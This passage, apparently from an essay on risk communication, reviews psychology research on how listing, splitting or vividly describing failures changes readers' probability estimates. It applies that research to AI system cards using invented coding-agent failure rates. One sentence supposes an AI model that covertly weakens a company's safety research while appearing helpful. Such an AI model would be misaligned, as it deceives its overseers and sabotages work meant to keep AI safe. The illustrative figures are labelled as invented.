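Russo and Kolzow tested whether the shortfall came from trust in the fault tree's author. They changed the cover story to make the tree more or less believable. Participants had clear expectations about what a credible tree should contain, but none of the shortfall was due to credibility. This is fairly strong evidence that people in these experiments were not simply trusting the author. The same may not be true of someone reading about an AI model in a document from the company that sells it, who has reasons both to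 respect the company's knowledge and to suspect its motives.

The availability explanation is ambiguous because people could judge "other" either by the examples they recall or by how hard it felt to recall them. These processes would have opposite effects when someone has to think of more causes. If people judge by the examples, a person who comes up with ten unlisted causes should give "other" a higher probability than a person who comes up with three. If they judge by effort, the person who has to find ten may struggle after the fifth, decide that there can't be many more, and give "other" a lower probability.

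*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found the second pattern in one experiment. People who generated more reasons for the failure found the task harder and gave "other" a lower share than people who generated fewer. In two further experiments, participants who knew relatively little about the subject relied on how easy the recall felt, while those who knew more relied on what they had recalled.

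This would explain why the 1988 study's remedy worked for managers, who could draw on their professional experience, and it suggests that it could backfire on beginners. An experienced software engineer asked for ten more ways a coding agent could fail will probably find them and raise the estimate for "other". Someone who has never used a coding agent may give up after two and conclude that the list was nearly complete. Nobody in these experiments judged an AI system, so this is only a prediction.

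These explanations could also apply to subjects other than cars and formats other than fault trees. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, note that both experts and non-experts consistently give possibilities less weight when they are packed together into a catch-all.

### How large the effect could be for an AI report

The coding agent's short list named only deleted data and leaked credentials, so "other" should rise by 32 points, from 8% to 40%. If readers moved only 16% of the omitted share to "other", as the students did on the tree without ignition, it would rise by about 5 points, to 13%.

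The table shows this for each rate from the car experiments, assuming that readers divide whatever is left between the two named failures in the right proportion. The last column is for readers who know that 120 in 10,000 tasks end in deleted data or leaked credentials, but don't know how many fail overall.

| Omitted share that moves to "other" | "Other" | Deleted data | Failed tasks expected in 10,000 |
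|---|---|---|---|
| 16% (students, no ignition) | 13% | 51% | 138 |
| 28% (students, no battery) | 17% | 48% | 145 |
| 41% (mechanics, no ignition) | 21% | 46% | 152 |
| 100% (full allowance) | 40% | 35% | 200 |

Even at the mechanics' rate, readers would miss almost a quarter of the failed tasks. These numbers illustrate scale and are not a forecast, because every rate comes from small groups thinking about cars. Readers of AI reports differ from those groups in ways that could raise or lower the rate. A specialist who has read dozens of system cards may know what to expect on a list and notice what is missing. A newcomer knows much less about how coding agents fail than a student knows about cars, so has fewer unlisted failures to remember.

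The format of real reports probably makes readers underestimate omitted failures even more. The students had to put a number on a line marked "all other problems". Many system cards have no such line, so their readers never have to estimate how much is missing. Some cards do include a warning, such as the statement in OpenAI's GPT-4 card that it was not comprehensive. The students' instructions included much the same warning, but those who saw the tree without ignition still underestimated "other" by about 33 points.

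The three groups with pruned trees knew that a list of causes is never complete. They gave "other" between 14% and 23%, compared with 6% to 8% on the full tree, but the increase was less than half of what the missing branches required. People sometimes summarise this research by saying that readers treat unlisted failures as having a probability near zero. That is misleading about "other" itself. As a description of how much the removed branches counted, it is roughly right for the 29 students who saw no ignition branch and too strong for everyone else.

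## Why does naming or splitting a failure raise its estimate?

Authors can add to a list of failures by naming particular cases within a broad category or by giving one failure two entries. Either change can raise people's estimates, and psychologists have two main explanations. Support theory holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that a fuller description brings more evidence to mind. Partition dependence holds that people start by dividing the probability evenly among the entries on a list, so a failure with two entries starts with two shares.

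The explanations predict different effects if a developer rewrites a system card. Under support theory, adding examples to the entry for deleted data could make readers think deletions are more common. If readers mostly start by giving each entry equal probability, the examples would have little effect, but adding a second entry for deleted data would raise their estimate.

### Support theory

In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler assign probabilities to descriptions instead of events. "Death in an accident" covers the same deaths as "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident", yet people generally judge the longer description more probable. Redelmeier and colleagues compare this to measuring a coastline, which comes out longer on a more detailed map.

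Each description has some amount of support, which means the strength of the evidence for it that a person has in mind. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the formula that turns support into a probability:

P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

A is the description the person is judging, B is the alternative, and s is support. Support can come from statistics, such as the local homicide rate, or from an impression, such as how well a student fits the stereotype of an engineer.

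The theory also says what happens to support when an author breaks a category H into two parts, H1 and H2, that do not overlap:

s(H) ≤ s(H1 or H2) ≤ s(H1) + s(H2)

The left-hand quantity is the support for the general description. The middle one is the support for a single entry that names both parts, which psychologists call unpacking. The right-hand one is the total when people judge each part separately. Koehler and colleagues cite work by Rottenstreich and Tversky for this two-step form. The signs allow the quantities to be equal, and some later experiments found that unpacking can lower an estimate.

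Suppose a reader has to judge what share of the invented coding agent's serious failures harm the user's data. The correct answer is 60%, because 35% delete data and 25% leak credentials. If the system card lists each of the five kinds of failure separately, the reader gives each one the correct support. If the card groups several failures under a general heading, the reader gives them only three-quarters of that support. The two data failures therefore get support of 60 as separate entries and 45 under a general heading. A single entry that names both gets 52, a figure made up to fall between those two.

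| Entries for harm to data | Entries for everything else | Support | Judged share of harm to data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general entry | One general entry | 45 and 30 | 60% |
| One entry naming both failures | One general entry | 52 and 30 | 63% |
| Two entries | One general entry | 60 and 30 | 67% |
| One general entry | Three entries | 45 and 40 | 53% |
| Two entries | Three entries | 60 and 40 | 60% |

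The reader gets the right answer from both the vaguest card and the most detailed one, because the discount applies equally to both sides or not at all. The reader makes mistakes when a card goes into detail on only one side.

Estimates of the overall chance of failure are more prone to this problem because system cards rarely list the ways a task can go well. If "a serious failure" has a support of 15 and "no serious failure" has 985, the reader puts the chance of failure at 1.5%. If naming the failures raises their support to 20, the estimate rises to 2.0%. If the true rate is 2%, the list has corrected an underestimate, but the same increase would lead a reader who started at 2% to overestimate the risk.

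### Four studies in medicine

Redelmeier and colleagues tested the theory in four studies, beginning with the Stanford doctors who gave the unlisted diagnoses 50% instead of 69%. The shorter list also raised the estimate for gastroenteritis, which was on both lists. Doctors gave it 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

In terms of support theory, the doctors who saw the short list gave the possibilities it left out about 45% of the support that the other doctors gave them on the long list. (If support for the two named diagnoses stays at 31 points, support for the rest must fall from 69 points to 31 for each group to get 50%.) We can't tell from the study why this happened. The doctors may have forgotten appendicitis, remembered it but given it too little attention, or taken its absence from the list as a hint that it was unlikely.

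The next study ruled out forgetting as an explanation. The researchers gave 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University a description of a 67-year-old retired farmer with a heart attack. Each physician judged only one of four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dying during this admission | 14% |
| Surviving the admission but dying within one year | 26% |
| Living for more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
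| Surviving for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The total should have been 100%, because the patient must have exactly one of these outcomes. The 164% is imprecise because there were so few physicians, but the margin of error runs from 134% to 194%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Physicians already know that a heart-attack patient might die in hospital or live for another five years. Redelmeier and colleagues concluded that the question had drawn attention to one stretch of time and away from the rest. The average in all four groups was also higher than the frequency in the medical literature. This is therefore a rare case in which we know that naming a possibility made the estimate too high, rather than merely correcting an earlier underestimate.

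When 149 medical students in Toronto judged the same farmer, their estimates of his chances of surviving and of dying in hospital totaled 99%, with a margin of error from 94% to 104%. This shows that people don't simply overestimate whatever a researcher asks them about. Support theory predicts a total of 100% because surviving is as definite as dying, which leaves no vague remainder for people to discount. The comparison would be cleaner if the same kind of people had answered both sets of questions, since the students put the chance of dying in hospital at 21% and the physicians put it at 14%.

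In the last study, another 148 Toronto students made a decision instead of estimating a probability. They read about a 43-year-old journalist with lupus, an immune disease, who had had a fever and a headache for two days. Both versions said that many diagnoses were possible. One gave only sinusitis as an example, while the other added four more, including an infection inside the skull and bleeding around the brain. Of the students who read the short version, 20% recommended a CT scan of the head, compared with 32% of those who read the long one.

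So the effect doesn't come only from how people use percentage scales. The study doesn't show whether the students had forgotten the more serious diagnoses or took the sentence as a colleague's advice. Redelmeier and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant, but if about 74 students read each version, it could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 26 points. The study also doesn't establish which group made the better decision. It may have been the group that ordered more scans, because the patient took steroids every day, which can make infections more likely.

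### People who knew all the alternatives

Koehler and colleagues found the same inflation among people who had just seen a complete list of the possibilities. They told 115 Stanford students and staff that certain students at a large university were all majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. For each student, participants learned one course the student had taken and judged the chance that the student had a particular major. The instructions explained that a 35% chance of one major left 65% for the others. Even so, only 7 of the 115 gave the four majors probabilities that added up to 100% or less.

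The participants' totals were also higher for courses more closely related to the social sciences. A separate group had rated statistics and Western civilisation as closely related, and French literature and modern physics as much less so. The total probability shouldn't change with the course, because the students were all social scientists whichever course they took. A course in statistics might favour economics over sociology, but it can't make all four majors more likely at once.

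Koehler and colleagues explain this by proposing that people discount the alternatives more when the evidence for one option is strong. When there is a lot of evidence for psychology, people don't go through economics, political science and sociology one by one, so those majors lose more of their support. People consider the alternatives more carefully when the evidence for psychology is weak.

Something similar could happen when a reader learns that the coding agent had administrator access on every task it failed. That access makes deleted data, leaked credentials and unauthorised purchases all seem more plausible. A reader who judged these failures one at a time might raise the estimated share of each, even though the shares of all the failures must still total 100%.

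The effect is smaller when people can compare their new answer with their old one. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, studied 32 men trained in planning searches for lost people, who averaged 13.5 years in search and rescue. Planners divide a search area into segments and give a probability to each segment and to the "rest of the world", a catch-all for everywhere they don't intend to look. According to Hill, long delays in finding someone most often happen because the person has left the search area and the planners have been too slow to extend it.

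Hill showed the planners a map of the place where a fictional deer hunter had gone missing and asked how likely he was to be inside or outside the search area. Half of the planners then estimated the probability of each of five ways he could have left the area, and the other half estimated the probability that he was in each of five segments inside it. All of them then answered the original question again. On average, the planners who had considered ways out raised their estimate that he was outside from 19% to 22%, while those who had considered the segments lowered theirs from 16% to 14%.

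The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but only 11 of the 32 planners raised their estimate for the side they had considered in detail. Greater experience did not appear to protect them from the effect. Their estimates changed by an average of 2 or 3 points, far less than the Stanford doctors' 19-point gap. One likely reason is that each planner had already committed to an estimate, whereas each doctor saw only one list. Someone who opens a system card without a prior estimate is more like the doctors.

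### Starting from an even split

Partition dependence can occur even when people don't discount vague descriptions. Fox and Rottenstreich demonstrated it in 2003, and Fox and Clemen followed with five studies in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005). Fox and Clemen argued that people typically start by giving every category the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Their estimates therefore end up too close to an even split and change when the categories change.

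*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008) expresses this as a weighted mix of the support for an event and a prior belief that all the events are equally likely. A simple version for a list of n entries is:

judged share = weight × (1 ÷ n) + (1 − weight) × the share that the reader's knowledge suggests

Suppose a list has four entries, and a reader would give one of the failures a 10% share based on knowledge alone. If the reader puts a weight of 0.4 on an even split across the entries and 0.6 on that knowledge, the failure's judged share is 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 10% = 16%. If the author divides the failure into two halves of 5% each, the list has five entries, and each half gets 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11%, for a total of 22%. The failure's judged share rises by 6 points even though the reader has learned nothing new about it.

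| Weight on the even split | Failure as one of four entries | Failure as two of five entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 16% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 22% |
| 1 | 25% | 40% |

*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) provides the best recent evidence on the weight. It repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's experiments with 603 American adults, compared with 42 to 144 participants in each original experiment. Everyone judged the same events, but the questions were worded in two ways. For example, "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, so an even split gives Sunday 50%. "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven days, so an even split gives it 14%.

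The last column of the table shows the weight that would explain the difference between the two averages if everyone divided the possibilities as the wording suggested.

| Event | Average when wording suggests yes or no (even share 50%) | Average when wording suggests a longer list (even share) | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 32% | 27% (14%) | 0.15 |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse title | 28% | 25% (14%) | 0.08 |
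| IBM rises most of 30 shares | 20% | 18% (3%) | 0.04 |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 57% | 67% (71%) | 0.47 |
| An applicant gets one of 10 jobs for 100 people | 60% | 48% (10%) | 0.31 |

All five differences are in the predicted direction, including the one for the weekday question, where the longer list should raise the estimate instead of lowering it. The IBM difference may be due to chance, and the lacrosse result passed only one of two statistical tests. Ding and Feldman called the replication mostly successful, with weaker effects than in the original. The implied weights average about 0.2, so the 0.4 in the example above is towards the high end. At 0.2, splitting the 10% failure would raise its share from 13% to 16%.

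An average weight can also hide big differences between people. When the wording suggested seven days, 48% of participants gave Sunday a probability within 5 points of one in seven, compared with 34% when it suggested yes or no. Some participants may have answered with the even share, while others may have ignored the wording.

Ding and Feldman also offered their participants a choice between a certain $10 and $50 if IBM's shares rose more than any of the other 29. In the original experiment, 23% took the gamble when the wording suggested yes or no, and 11% when it suggested a list of 30. In the replication, 21% and 24% did, with no clear difference between them. The money was hypothetical this time, but the Toronto students' CT scans were hypothetical too. A change in wording that moves a stated probability by a few points may therefore not change decisions.

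### Which explanation fits better?

Both explanations can account for the two totals in the heart-attack studies. If a physician who considers one outcome starts from 50%, an even split between "yes" and "no", the starting points for four outcomes add up to 200%, so an average total above 100% is unsurprising. The starting points for two outcomes add up to 100%, which fits the students' 99%.

The car experiment is a better test. Besides removing branches from their tree, Fischhoff and colleagues presented one branch as two, and people then judged its causes more important. They also added detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches while keeping the same branches, which had only small effects.

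An even split explains both results, because a second branch gets a second portion, whereas extra detail leaves the number of portions unchanged. Support theory can explain the result for detail across the whole tree, since shares stay the same if every branch gains support in the same proportion. But under the theory, detail on only some of the branches should have raised their shares. The theory can fit a small effect if naming the parts of a category adds little support and judging them separately adds much more, a pattern that its inequality allows but doesn't predict.

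Other results are harder for the even split to explain. In the heart-attack study, a total of 164% would require a weight of 0.64, which would make every estimate at least 32% (0.64 × 50%). But the physicians gave the two fatal outcomes only 14% and 26%. Support theory can reproduce all four figures if the physicians' underlying shares were about 6%, 13%, 33% and 48% and they counted unnamed outcomes at 41% of their full weight. This fit is weak evidence on its own, since four adjustable numbers can often match four results, but the even-split formula has just as many and can't match them unless the physicians used a different weight for each outcome.

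Reliance on an even split also can't fully explain the results from the car trees with missing branches. Going from seven entries to four increases the even share from 14.3% to 25%, so someone who relied completely on an even split would add at most 10.7 points to any named cause. But the students who saw no ignition branch gave the battery 16.8 points more than those who saw the full tree. A fixed weight on an even split also can't explain why a course in statistics raised the total for all four majors.

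The Stanford doctors' answers fit neither explanation well. Because the answers had to total 100%, ectopic pregnancy must have averaged about 19% on the short list and 15% on the long one. Ectopic pregnancy therefore lost 4 points when the list grew, while gastroenteritis lost 15. An even split predicts a loss of 9 or 10 points for each. Support theory predicts losses in proportion to the short-list estimates, or about 12 points for gastroenteritis and 7 for ectopic pregnancy. The groups were small, so the mismatch may be due to chance. Reading the word "appendicitis" may also have made gastroenteritis look like a poor explanation for pain in the lower right of the abdomen.

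The two processes can occur together, since a reader might start from an even split and then adjust it using whatever evidence the descriptions bring to mind. On present evidence, the even split better explains why a second entry matters more than extra detail, while support theory better explains why people give so much less weight to possibilities that aren't named. For a system card, the 1978 results suggest that listing deleted data under two entries would affect readers more than adding a paragraph to the existing entry. But those results come from people dividing up reasons why a car won't start, a subject they already knew. A paragraph about a failure that readers had never heard of could have a larger effect.

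Splitting an entry can make readers' estimates more or less accurate, because an even split across the list pulls estimates of common failures down and pushes estimates of rare ones up. With a weight of 0.2 on the even split, a reader of the coding agent's five-entry list would give deleted data 32% instead of the correct 35%. If the author split that entry into deleted files and deleted records, the reader would give the pair 35%. Unauthorised purchases cause 12% of serious failures, but the reader would give them 14% as one entry and 16% as two.

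### Could readers be taking a hint?

Testers may split a category of failure because they have found many cases of it, so a reader who takes the extra entries as a sign that the failure is common may be right.

Such hints are unlikely to explain the results of several of the experiments. The Tel Aviv physicians knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, so a question about dying in hospital was no sign that the farmer was likely to die there. Each of Koehler and colleagues' participants judged all four majors, so none stood out. In another experiment, people took the last digit of their own phone number and estimated the percentage of couples with that many children. They had no reason to see the digit as a clue about family size, yet the average estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100%.

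Ding and Feldman's questions are an especially clean test because both wordings asked about the same Sunday and neither mentioned anything the other left out. The answers differed by only 5 points. This suggests that when an extra entry in an everyday list mentions something new, part of a larger increase could come from readers treating that entry as information.

Hints from the author also don't easily explain why added detail had only a small effect in the car experiment. Describing the fuel system at length seems to signal its importance about as clearly as splitting it into two branches. If readers were mainly responding to such signals, the detail should have had a larger effect.

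A developer's choice of entries can also mislead readers who treat it as a hint about how often testers saw each failure. A company that wanted a failure to look minor could merge it into a broad category, and readers who saw no separate entry for it might wrongly conclude that testers had seldom seen it.

Researchers could separate the effect of the format from the effect of any hint in the developer's choice of entries by showing readers the coding agent's data deletions as either one entry or two, and telling half of them that a computer had chosen the number at random. If those readers still gave the split version a higher total estimate, the increase would come from the format. Any further increase among readers who thought the developer had chosen the entries would show how much they inferred from that choice.

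## Does describing a remote failure make it seem likely?

An author can make a failure stand out without splitting its entry or naming anything new. For example, the author might tell the story of how a coding agent wiped a customer's records instead of covering deleted data in one line. If readers of the story think deletions are more common, it is probably because they can picture one.

### What comes easily to mind

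Availability applies here to a single event instead of a catch-all. Judging how common things are by how easily they come to mind often works. In experiments with 877 people, Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, found that ease of recall generally tracked how common things were, but other factors also affected it and led to systematic errors.

Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which college students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans died each year from 40 causes. As a starting point, the researchers told them that motor-vehicle accidents caused 50,000 deaths. Participants usually knew which causes were common and which were rare, but they thought accidents killed as many people as disease, which killed about 15 times as many. They also thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, which killed 11 times as many.

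Guesswork could explain part of this. Someone who has no idea how many people die of botulism will probably guess too high, because the true figure is close to zero, and may guess too low for a very common disease. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, compared each cause with this trend. The causes people overestimated relative to the trend tended to be dramatic, such as fires and homicides, while those they underestimated, such as stroke and diabetes, tended to kill one person at a time.

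Newspapers had a similar slant. Two papers on opposite coasts ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The number of deaths the papers reported from each cause also correlated with people's estimates, at about 0.70. This correlation doesn't prove that the papers caused the errors, since editors may print what readers already consider important.

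### Experiments on imagining

Experimenters can get around this problem by choosing what people imagine. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than the other group did. Being told to imagine a Carter victory is no evidence of how Americans will vote, so the two groups should have given similar estimates.

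In Carroll's second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better record of wins and losses. A reader who pictures a failure might likewise think it more likely to happen to them without changing their estimate of the failure rate.

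Some of Carroll's participants also had to explain the event they imagined, and their predictions were no different from those of participants who only imagined it. Earlier researchers had thought that explaining an event makes it seem likelier because people think of causes for it. Carroll's results suggest that imagining an event is enough to make it seem likelier.

Later experiments extended the finding to events in people's own lives. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) summarises a study in which people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. This shows that imagining can affect behaviour, but the homeowners may have just wanted the service more.

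Sherman and colleagues found that imagining a disease can also make people think they are less likely to catch it, if the disease is hard to imagine. People may take the difficulty of picturing an event as a sign that it is improbable, much as people who had to think of many unlisted car faults gave "other" a lower share. Most readers can easily picture an agent deleting files, but an AI model that slowly weakens a company's safety research while appearing helpful is harder to picture. A long, abstract account of such a model could conceivably lower a reader's estimate of the risk.

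In the car experiment, adding detail to a fault tree had only small effects. The results above may differ because the descriptions led readers to imagine the event, whereas a longer list of battery faults probably doesn't make anybody imagine being stranded in a car park. Neither set of experiments tested this by comparing a list with a story.

### Recombinant DNA and nuclear waste

Slovic and colleagues used the availability heuristic to warn that discussing an improbable hazard may make it easier to imagine and therefore seem riskier, whatever the evidence. They gave two examples that could apply to AI risk reports, but neither is an experiment.

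The first is an anecdote about recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different sources. In the 1970s, leading researchers told the public about a remote risk of contamination by newly created organisms. According to a 1978 account that Slovic and colleagues quote, people at first praised the scientists for their sense of responsibility. Then the debate became heated, the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and in many discussions people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. The scientists who had warned of the risk were vilified and soon regretted speaking out.

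The account includes no measurements of how likely people thought contamination was before and after the warning. The public may have reacted as it did because publicity made the danger easier to imagine, or because the scientists who knew most about the technique had thought it worth a warning, which was a sensible reason to worry.

The other example is a conjecture about an engineer who argues that burying nuclear waste in a salt bed is safe. The engineer lists the ways radioactivity could escape and explains why each is improbable. Slovic and colleagues suggest that the audience might think, "I didn't realize there were that many things that could go wrong."

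That reaction could be reasonable. Suppose the engineer describes ten routes and gives each a chance of 1 in 100,000. If the list is complete, the total chance is at most 1 in 10,000. A listener who had assumed 1 in a million should now be much more worried, while one who had assumed 1 in 1,000 should be reassured. But a listener who now thinks a leak is probable has overreacted. One supporter of nuclear power complained that when laymen discuss what might happen, they "sometimes don't even bother to include the 'might'".

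Slovic and colleagues thought that vivid images could exaggerate the public's fears about nuclear power, but also that experts could overlook failures they found hard to imagine, and they did not conclude that the public was wrong.

### Headlines and arguments about AI

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI danger narratives, three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

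The table gives the effect of the existential headlines in points on each scale. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing many hypotheses, and a dash means the article gives no figure.

| What people rated | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
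| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made AI seem slightly more capable of existential harm. The increases in the first row are roughly what we would see if about one reader in four moved up one step on the five-point scale.

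The question also mixed capability with probability. It asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, and a reader could think AI capable of wiping out humanity but very unlikely to do it. Hoes and Gilardi recognised the problem and added a separate question about likelihood over the next ten years, but for that question they report effects only for the immediate harms.

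Despite critics' worries, extinction warnings don't seem to distract people from harms that AI is already causing, at least not people who have just read five headlines. The only fall in the table was in the rated impact of immediate harms. It narrowly missed significance after adjustment and did not recur in the larger third study. Readers in every group remained more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones.

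Other researchers asked directly for a probability. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans. People estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and answered again. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate started at 24% and rose by about 1.3%.

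Even this small change may not be due to the arguments. One of the eleven was a decoy claim that AI might contribute substantially to music production, and people reacted to it much as they did to the others. In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. So reading about a danger, even extinction, doesn't always make it seem more likely.

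People changed their minds more after a live event. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard book talk by Soares, who argues that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Kestin put counterarguments to Soares on stage. Among the 89 attendees who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate, and 2 lowered it.

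Newcomers and experts started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why the newcomers' estimates rose more. The newcomers may have learned more or been easier to persuade. There was no control group, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker who had just warned of extinction. They also heard an hour of argument and discussion, so this tested the effect of persuasion, not just of mentioning a danger.

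For a master's dissertation at Oxford, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or, as a control, no article. The frightening article raised estimates of existential risk the most, including estimates of its probability. Among its readers, 9% rated the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. But Johanna used only one article of each type, so something other than tone may have caused the difference, and she urges caution about the results.

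### When concern changes but policy views don't

All three of Johanna's articles increased support for regulating AI. The hopeful article raised estimates of the risk the least, but its readers had the highest average support, though the difference was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that they thought regulation would work better. Readers' policy views are therefore a poor guide to how probable they think a failure is.

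Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, found a similar gap between how close a danger feels and what people want done about it. Participants wrote a story with an AI system about how cuts to science funding or a cyberattack on satellites would affect their own lives. This made the two dangers feel closer than reading an expert's story on the same subject did, by almost the same amount: 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers typically vary). The effect on policy views was 0.54 for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding, perhaps because people already had firmer opinions about funding.

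Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't ask participants how likely either danger was, but participants' comments suggest that vivid detail can make a story less believable. Many said the 14-month wait to see a specialist made the science-funding story effective, but many others found it hard to believe. One participant called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

Warning of extinction also seems to be a poor way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk performed worst of all the themes. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) describes a trial by Social Change Lab with 3,467 British adults. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms from AI scored 100 and human extinction scored 14. Neither result measures how likely participants thought extinction was, so they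 may still have considered it quite likely.

Even a large change in belief can leave behaviour unchanged. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* reports an experiment with 993 parents. Those who read about a risk to children's quantitative skills went from thinking AI helped those skills to thinking it harmed them. They wanted AI tools for their own children as much as before, but they were more likely to support restrictions on everyone.

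### Correction or overreaction?

When an estimate rises after someone mentions a danger, the new estimate may be more accurate. Slovic and colleagues cite research on flood plain residents who had trouble imagining floods worse than any they had experienced. A vivid description of a larger flood might have corrected their estimates.

Many people may never have thought of AI as a danger. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, 34% included AI. When Rethink Priorities asked about AI specifically, the most common estimate of the chance that it would cause extinction by 2100 was about 1%, and the median was about 15%. The median in the survey of AI researchers that Kestin and Soares cite was 5%. If that were the true chance, the people at 1% would be too low and at least half the public would be too high.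 Raising everyone's estimate by the same amount would therefore make some estimates more accurate and others less accurate.

The coding agent is easier to judge because readers can compare their estimates with the test results. The table gives invented averages for three groups of readers, in failed tasks per 10,000.

| Failure | True rate | Not mentioned | Mentioned in one line | Described vividly |
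|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted data | 70 | 30 | 60 | 110 |
| Unauthorised purchases | 24 | 40 | 45 | 80 |

A one-line mention of deleted data brings readers' estimates much closer to the truth. The vivid account raises them too far, leaving them 40 tasks too high instead of 40 too low. Readers already overestimate unauthorised purchases without a mention, so both descriptions make their estimates less accurate. Estimates rise in all four cases, so a researcher who recorded only the rise would miss whether accuracy had improved.

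To tell whether a higher estimate is a correction or an overreaction, researchers therefore need failures with known rates, including some that readers overestimate. They should randomly assign readers to a plain or vivid description of the same facts and see which group's estimates are closer to the known rates. An estimate that doesn't rise may also be inaccurate. In *Thinking of future as an older individual increases perceived risks*, imagining old age raised people's risk estimates for age-related diseases but not for COVID-19, possibly because they already greatly overestimated the risk of COVID-19.

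The survey itself can also affect the result. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in a survey of AI researchers because he thought that questions about extinction promoted the idea that AI could cause it. If he is right, a before-and-after survey can miss part of the effect, because its first question already mentions the danger. Researchers can avoid this by surveying separate groups once each.

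Nobody knows the true rate of AI catastrophes, so no test of this kind can settle how likely one is. Researchers could instead ask readers to forecast less serious incidents over the next six months. Suppose readers of a plain report give each of 20 incidents a 5% chance, and readers of a vivid one give each a 15% chance. The plain report's readers would be closer if only 1 incident happened, and the vivid report's readers would be closer if 3 did. Researchers would need many more than 20 incidents to be confident which group forecasts better, and people who forecast minor incidents well might still misjudge a catastrophe.

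## When does a longer list make failure seem less likely?

In some experiments, people gave an event a lower probability when its description included examples. In others, people who read about more causes or more side effects thought a danger was less likely or less serious. A developer who lists extra failures to be transparent could therefore leave readers less worried than they should be.

### Typical and unusual examples

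Support theory predicts that naming examples of an event raises its judged probability or leaves it unchanged. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (2004), Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that typical examples, such as England and France for "a European country", had no effect on people's estimates, while atypical ones lowered them. For instance, people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease", though both descriptions cover the same deaths.

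Psychologists call this pattern superadditivity:

P("a disease") > P("pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease")

Sloman and colleagues propose that this happens because people interpret a category narrowly. The words "a disease" bring to mind typical killers such as cancer and heart attacks. When a description names pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis, people think about those instead of cancer. They know that cancer belongs under "any other disease" but give it too little thought, so their estimate falls. An unusual example can instead raise the estimate if people find it more likely than the examples it replaces.

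In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) measured the effect with 162 students in Britain and the United States. In one question, students read about Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, and judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets rather than love them all. One version named tarantulas, a typical pet for a child to hate, and another named horses.

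| What the students read | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| A general question | 56.2% |
| A question that named a typical example | 57.3% |
| A question that named an unusual example | 44.6% |
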